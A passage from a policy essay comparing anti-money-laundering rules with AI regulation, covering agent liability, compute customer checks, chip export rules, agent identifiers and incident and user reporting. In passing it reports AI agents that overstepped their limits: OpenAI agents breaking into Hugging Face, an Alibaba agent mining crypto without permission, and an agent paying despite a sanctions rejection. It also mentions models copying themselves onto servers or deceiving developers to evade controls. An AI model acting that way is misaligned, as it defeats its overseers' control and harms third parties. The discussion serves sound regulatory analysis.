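A US statute from 2000 on electronic signatures has the same weakness. A contract made by an "electronic agent" is valid so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and courts have to decide when it is.

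In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, a law that depends on intent could leave people who use the programs to act for them immune from liability. They suggest avoiding the question of intent by holding the people and companies behind the programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care, or in some cases to strict liability. The law can also presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions.

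AML law already relies largely on objective tests such as "reason to suspect" and "reasonably designed". A company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent going wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployers ought to know about such harm because of the published incidents. Negligence law requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, and the paper concludes that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the deployer.

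California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack uses this type of theory. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. California does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to break in.

Objective standards are a much less attractive basis for prison. Larkfield might deserve a large fine for giving an agent a wallet and a deadline but no instruction to stop when a payment was refused. Sending Ruth to prison for the same omission would be harsh, and a new crime of careless deployment would deter many harmless uses. Blycha and colleagues also worry that the scale of strict civil liability will discourage companies from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the exposure. Amazon's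 and Apple's settlements suggest that OFAC's liability is bearable for large companies that disclose, but a private plaintiff, unlike OFAC, has no reason to offer a discount for disclosure.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, even from their users. They propose that the law impose duties on the agents themselves without making them legal persons with rights. Courts could then find that an agent had broken the law, and governments could require law-following design before anyone deploys an agent in a sensitive role.

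This proposal would help most with the rerouted $8,000 payment. Larkfield's agent had seen the rejection, so a duty to stop there would have prevented the payment. An agent could also check every seller against the sanctions list before spending two cents, which no human would do. But it can't look up whether an unlisted company is secretly half-owned by a listed person, and if it refused whenever it was unsure, it would block too many legitimate payments, as cautious filters do. It would also need to know whose law to follow when a supplier is in one of the countries that forbid compliance with American sanctions. And because nobody can fine or imprison the agent, any penalty for disobedience would still fall on the developer or the deployer.

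### What regulators have told firms

FATF's paper is mostly about criminals using AI, and it doesn't discuss who is liable when an agent goes wrong. It says no consistent or enforceable global standard exists for AI. It points to FATF's Recommendation 15, which requires regulated firms to assess the risks of new technologies, so a bank that lets customers' agents make payments should already have assessed the risks of doing so. One country told FATF that it was considering making the use of AI in a crime a separate offence or a reason for a longer sentence.

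Singapore has gone further on agents, though without binding rules. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI that asks organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible payment. Organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. Approval could have helped at Larkfield only if the approver saw the sanctions match, since someone shown 40 unremarkable invoices would probably approve each one quickly. An approver who saw the match and approved the payment anyway would have the knowledge that prosecutors need to prove.

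The DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026 and warned that it was not policy. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* interprets the paper as leaving organisations responsible for legal compliance however autonomous their agents are. It also divides the practical work: model providers handle monitoring and emergency controls, companies that build systems on those models adapt the controls, and deployers oversee the agents in use.

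The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the four, announced in October that it would develop a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). It set out its expectations the next month in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they built the system or bought it. A business can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Under that approach, the developer that keeps its customers' wallet keys would have to consider whether what its agent does amounts to providing payment services.

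The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who act through AI agents. A firm should work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or sent from a wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities it would take on. Officials elsewhere have similar concerns. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that financial officials "on opposite sides of the world" raised the same two problems on 16 November: keeping institutions accountable for their own agents, and checking that a customer's agent has authority to move money.

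FinCEN and OFAC appear to have issued no guidance on AI agents. OFAC may see no need, since Larkfield is already strictly liable for sanctions violations. FinCEN has more questions to settle, starting with whether a developer that shares a wallet key with its customer is a money transmitter. After the Samourai and Storm prosecutions, developers have little reason to rely on their own reading of FinCEN's 2019 guidance.

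## Anti-money-laundering tools proposed for AI

FinCEN and OFAC have said little about AI agents, but others have borrowed ideas from AML law for regulating AI itself. Researchers want companies that rent out computing power to check their customers as banks do, and AI agents to carry identifiers much as payments carry names. Some governments already make AI companies report dangerous incidents. Since a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, politicians have argued over whether the companies should also have to report dangerous users.

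### Customer checks for computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make those companies identify their largest customers. Egan and Heim suggested starting the duty at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, a level that only a handful of developers had reached.

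Suppose a start-up called Corvid rents chips from a cloud company in Virginia. The cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it can work out how much computation Corvid has used without looking at its code or data. Warnings would go off at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before Corvid crossed it, the cloud company would have to verify Corvid's registration, directors and owners, and ask in broad terms what the computation was for. If Corvid matched a high-risk profile, for example because its source of funding was unclear, the cloud company would report it to the government. The cloud company could also cut off Corvid's access at any time, which a chip exporter can't do once it has shipped the chips.

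Egan and Heim drew lessons from banking. US regulators barely enforced the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules until 1985, and banks largely ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers then began splitting cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Corvid could similarly split its work across several cloud companies, so Egan and Heim want the companies to share information about customers, though antitrust law may restrict this. Banks have a statutory safe harbour for this kind of sharing, and FinCEN confirmed in June 2026 that suspicion of fraud is enough to use it, according to Gibson Dunn.

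The comparison with banks is weakest when it comes to spotting suspicious activity. A bank can see payments and knows which crimes it is looking for. A cloud company usually can't see what its customer is computing, and training a large model is not a crime, so the customer may have done nothing suspicious. A report on Corvid would identify who was training a large model, as a threshold report identifies who deposited a lot of cash, but it wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous. The scheme would also miss developers that own their chips, unless the government extended it to them. It would miss capable models trained with less computation too, which is why Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews of the threshold.

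They also hoped that a law due to take effect in January 2024 would help against shell companies by requiring US companies to tell FinCEN who owned them. FinCEN has since limited that duty to foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, as Gibson Dunn explains, so a cloud company dealing with a Delaware shell would have to rely mostly on what the shell told it.

Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that the customer might be an AI, such as a model trying to copy itself onto rented servers, and that it could not pass a check that required a legal entity. This use of the scheme has no counterpart in banking. The check would only stop a model that tried to open a new account, so it would not have stopped the Alibaba agent that mined crypto without permission, which was already running on its developers' computers.

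### From customer checks to chip licences

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). The checks would have covered all foreign customers, however little they rented, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The idea came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. In October 2023 President Biden extended it to cover the training of large AI models. Under the proposal, a cloud company would have had to report a foreign customer when it had "knowledge" that the customer was training such a model.

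The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called such checks costly, burdensome and ineffective against abuse at scale. This objection is fair for hackers, who can open many small accounts with stolen identities. It is much less persuasive for AI training, because a customer who spends tens of millions of dollars on chips will usually have negotiated with the sales team. The proposal covered both problems, and the best objection to it applied to hacking, the part least related to AI.

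Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal that March, and the department appears never to have finalised it.

The government turned to export controls instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. The bureau says its new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip sales this way (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

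The rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The rule adds up data centres that are networked to work as one, so splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the licence requirement. It also applies to a data centre that takes on Chinese customers only after it has bought its chips. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

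ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving these countries must identify their end users. This is a form of customer check, but its purpose differs from that of Egan and Heim's. The threshold of twelve million units equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about two years to do the computation that outside researchers think went into GPT-4. The threshold is low because the rule, like sanctions screening, targets the customer's nationality much more than what the customer is building. The one large exception based on use covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

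Liability under the rule is less strict than under sanctions law, though. The duty to get a licence depends on "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts. A Malaysian data centre deceived by a well-disguised Chinese subsidiary would have a defence that Apple did not have in the SIS case. Commerce is relying partly on pressure between governments, as FATF does with its grey list. Stan reports that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements.

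Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a blanket ban on Chinese access to cloud chips would drive customers to other providers. They preferred to monitor first and restrict only particular companies. The November rule stops short of a blanket ban but is closer to one than to their proposal. The government has also put customer checks into its licences for chips sold to China itself. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists these checks and safeguards on remote access among the conditions for case-by-case approval since January 2026.

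### Identifiers for AI agents

When Larkfield's agent buys two cents' worth of shipping data, the website doesn't know whose agent it is. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier. The people and programs dealing with it could use the identifier to look up information such as which model it runs on, whether anyone has certified it and whether it has caused incidents. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and other colleagues distinguish such identifiers from "identity binding", which ties an agent's actions to a person or company that the law already recognises. Without that binding, an agent could have an identifier with a long record but no link to anyone who could be sued.

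The industry's "know your agent" schemes differ on whether they identify who is behind an agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a cryptographic key, and the shop checks the signature against a directory. Visa knows which company registered the key. An Ethereum standard called ERC-8004 lets anyone enter an agent in a public registry where others can leave feedback. The entry shows that the agent still has the same keyholder, but the keyholder can stay anonymous.

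No US federal or EU law appears to require any of this. The US standards agency NIST began work on agent identity in early 2026, but its standards are voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI, but this doesn't help a website dealing with an agent and wouldn't reveal the agent's owner.

The travel rule requires firms that a regulator can punish to check who the payer is and pass the name on. Nobody has a duty to check who is behind an AI agent's identifier, or to refuse an agent that has none. A card network can make its own rules for the payments it handles, but a website that earns two cents a query has little reason to turn away an anonymous customer, since it would lose the sale. The travel rule's sunrise issue is the same problem, except that the firms involved had licences they could lose.

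Agents are also easier to copy than bank accounts. Larkfield could run a thousand instances of its agent, and each could hand part of its task to another company's agent. If identifiers are free, a company can replace an instance that has a bad record with a clean one within a second, unless the record follows the company. Binding is therefore the more valuable half of the proposal, but it also reduces privacy more. Travel rule data goes to one other firm, whereas an identifier that named Larkfield to every website its agents visited would let those websites piece together its suppliers and plans. A registry could keep the name and release it only to investigators, though somebody would have to run the registry and verify the names.

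Identifying an agent can also work against its owner. Accurately labeling Perplexity's agent would have made it easier for Amazon to block. As long as websites try to keep agents out, owners of the agents most worth identifying will have a reason to disguise them as human users.

### Reporting incidents

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

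Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code that most leading developers have signed sets reporting deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property.

| | Suspicious activity report (US bank) | California incident report | EU incident report | OpenAI's police referrals in 2025 |
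|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reason to suspect a crime | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm |
| Subject | A customer | The developer's model | The developer's model | A user |
| Recipient | FinCEN | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Police |
| Deadline | 30 days, usually | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code | None |
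| Secrecy | The bank may not reveal the report | Exempt from public records requests | Authorities must protect confidential information | No special rule |
| Protection for the reporter | Customers can't sue over the report | For employees who blow the whistle | None specific to the report | Emergency exceptions in privacy law |

The incident reports are more like a company's disclosure of its own sanctions violations than like SARs. A bank filing a SAR reports somebody else's conduct and has nothing to lose by it, while a developer reports its own failure, and the report may help whoever sues it. To encourage disclosure, OFAC halves the base penalty for companies that come forward. California can penalize developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, but it offers no discount to those that report.

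The triggers also leave gaps. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was injured, so California's law would have covered the break-in only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the Act describes. Whether they did is arguable, because the break-in happened during a test, but not one designed to provoke an escape. The EU's code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, with a five-day deadline, but whether it would cover an unreleased model is also arguable. A duty triggered by suspicion, like a bank's, would have avoided some of these problems but produced a great many needless reports.

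### Tumbler Ridge and the reporting of users

In June 2025 one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff reviewed it. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in a letter that it closed the account for breaking its rules but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that would have led it to tell the police. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported that staff had considered contacting the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Six were under 14, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic. The shooter had kept using ChatGPT through other accounts.

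OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. It had told reporters that its threshold for referring users to police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (Seek Your Sounds), and it then changed its rules so that it would refer a similar case. It also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to get better at detecting banned users who return, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

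British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province filed in California, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Days later, Sharma said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). In October, OpenAI contested a demand by the province's privacy commissioner for documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

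Canada's federal government had already introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies. In *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026), one safety advocate said the bill's effect would depend heavily on the details. Canadian and American privacy laws allow but don't require companies to disclose information in life-threatening emergencies. A duty to disclose would have a precedent in US law, which requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find but doesn't require them to look for it.

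OpenAI's process in June 2025 resembled a bank's. A program raised an alert, a person reviewed it, and the company decided whether to report. The main difference was the standard for reporting. A bank whose staff were worried enough to discuss calling the authorities would almost certainly have had "reason to suspect", and could not have waited for the danger to become imminent.

A standard that low would do harm that a SAR mostly doesn't. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and the company reports one in 100,000 of them in a year for violent conversations. If five of those 5,000 people are planning an attack, the police will have 999 false leads for each real one, some of them teenagers writing horror stories. An innocent bank customer never learns of a SAR and usually isn't harmed by it, but an innocent chatbot user visited by the police would know about it and could be harmed. Banks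 send SARs to FinCEN, which lets investigators search them, so a SAR can go unused until someone has another reason to look into the customer. A similar office for AI companies could match reports about one person from several chatbots. But it would also be a government archive of private conversations, and people with violent thoughts might stop talking about them to anything that could report them.

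Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so that they can watch it. OpenAI's ban revealed to the user that the company had noticed, and the user opened another account. An AI company that kept a dangerous account open would help the police but might also help the user, so a reporting law would need to specify whether monitoring or closing the account takes priority.

The secrecy of SARs makes more sense before an attack than after it, and it would be hard to defend in a case like this one. Under the same rules, OpenAI could not have told the public whether it had filed a report, and British Columbia's argument with the company would have taken place mostly out of public view.

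Legal protection matters most for how companies will behave. American banks have little to fear from private lawsuits over filing or not filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). British Columbia's claim, if it succeeds, would make it expensive for AI companies not to report a dangerous user. If they also faced little risk from reporting innocent users, a cautious company would report almost anything.

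### Do the original rules work?

Banks and other financial institutions filed about 4.7 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) with FinCEN in fiscal year 2024. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) cites an average of about two hours to prepare one, and up to 21 for a complex case. At two hours each, preparing a year's SARs would take about 4,700 people working full time, not counting the far larger job of checking customers and clearing alerts.

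Estimates of how many reports get used depend on the measure. In Denmark, banks and other firms filed over 80,000 in 2023, and fewer than half received any follow-up, according to Axelsen and colleagues. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members for 2017 and found that a median of 4% of their SARs led to a follow-up request from law enforcement. That figure understates use, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The institute was also lobbying for fewer reports. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed investigators instead, and estimated that 72% of staff at six federal agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, since most investigators can use the reports even if most reports go unused.

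Authorities recover little of the money that criminals launder. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that criminals launder $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. *No Country for Dirty Money?*, by Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, cites estimates that authorities intercept or seize 0.1% to 1.1% of illicit money. Axelsen and colleagues put illicit flows higher, at $3.1 trillion, and compliance spending at more than $200 billion in 2023. Applying those percentages to $3.1 trillion, authorities recover $3 billion to $34 billion, so firms spend roughly six or more times that amount on compliance.

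These numbers are all uncertain. Nobody can count hidden money, and the spending estimate draws on LexisNexis, which sells compliance software. GAO examined the books of 11 American banks and found a real but much less dramatic burden, with direct costs in 2018 of between 0.4% and 2.4% of operating expenses. Smaller banks generally spent a larger share.

Better evidence comes from comparing countries whose rules changed at different times. Fracassi and colleagues did this using the staggered dates of FATF's country evaluations, which push governments to tighten their rules. They found that the evaluations increased the detection of laundering cases by 37%, but had no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking. Trade between countries fell by 4%, mostly in goods that launderers favour, and foreign direct investment rose by 8%. Detection would be expected to rise if governments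 looked harder, so the increase doesn't show that laundering fell.

When one jurisdiction tightens its rules, some of the money moves to another. RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home* summarises a study by Colella, Maskus and Peri (2025) of Caribbean financial centres that tightened their rules in 2009. American counties with strong links to those centres lost offshore connections and gained new businesses at home, especially ones that handle a lot of cash. Strict American rules on renting chips could have a similar effect if customers can go to providers elsewhere, a risk Egan and Heim saw in acting alone.

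In their long research review, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) find no evidence that laundering is declining or has become harder or more expensive, although the rules have become more comprehensive and intrusive. They blame governments that never carried out parts of the system they had pushed for, weak supervision, and big banks that repeatedly failed to do their jobs. They also find evidence that the system helps authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises.

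Two of the side effects bear on reporting by AI companies. The economist Előd Takáts described one in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). As with sanctions filters, regulators fine banks only for what they miss, so banks report weaker suspicions as fines rise. Suppose an investigator can read 100 reports. If banks send 200, and 20 concern real launderers, she will find about ten. If they send 2,000, and 22 concern real launderers, she will find about one, unless she has a good way to sort the reports. Software has made sorting easier since 2011, and AI will make it easier still, but AI will also make reports easier to write.

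Firms also drop customers who are expensive to check. In a survey of banks along the US border with Mexico, GAO estimated that 80% had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to AML risk. Cloud companies could similarly drop small foreign research groups, and a chatbot company that feared being sued over a user's violence could ban anyone who mentioned a gun.

Defenders of the rules reply that seizures are the wrong measure. Investigators consult reports years later in cases that began elsewhere, so a report that led to nothing at the time may still help convict someone. Seizures also don't reflect the people who gave up on crime because they couldn't hide the proceeds. Fracassi and colleagues accept that the interception figures miss this deterrent effect.

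The first part of the reply is persuasive, and both GAO's survey and Nazzari and Reuter's review support it. The deterrence claim is harder to believe. If the rules made laundering riskier, launderers should charge more for it. Axelsen and colleagues cite losses or fees of about 3%, which is little more than a shop pays to accept some credit cards. Prices in a criminal market are hard to observe, and the fee might be even lower without the rules, but a 3% charge is unlikely to deter many drug dealers.

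AI regulators could avoid part of this uncertainty by recording what happens to each report from the start, which US authorities mostly failed to do with SARs. California has made a modest beginning by requiring its Office of Emergency Services to publish, from January 2027, an anonymised annual summary of the incidents that developers report, though the office doesn't have to say whether the reports prevented anything.
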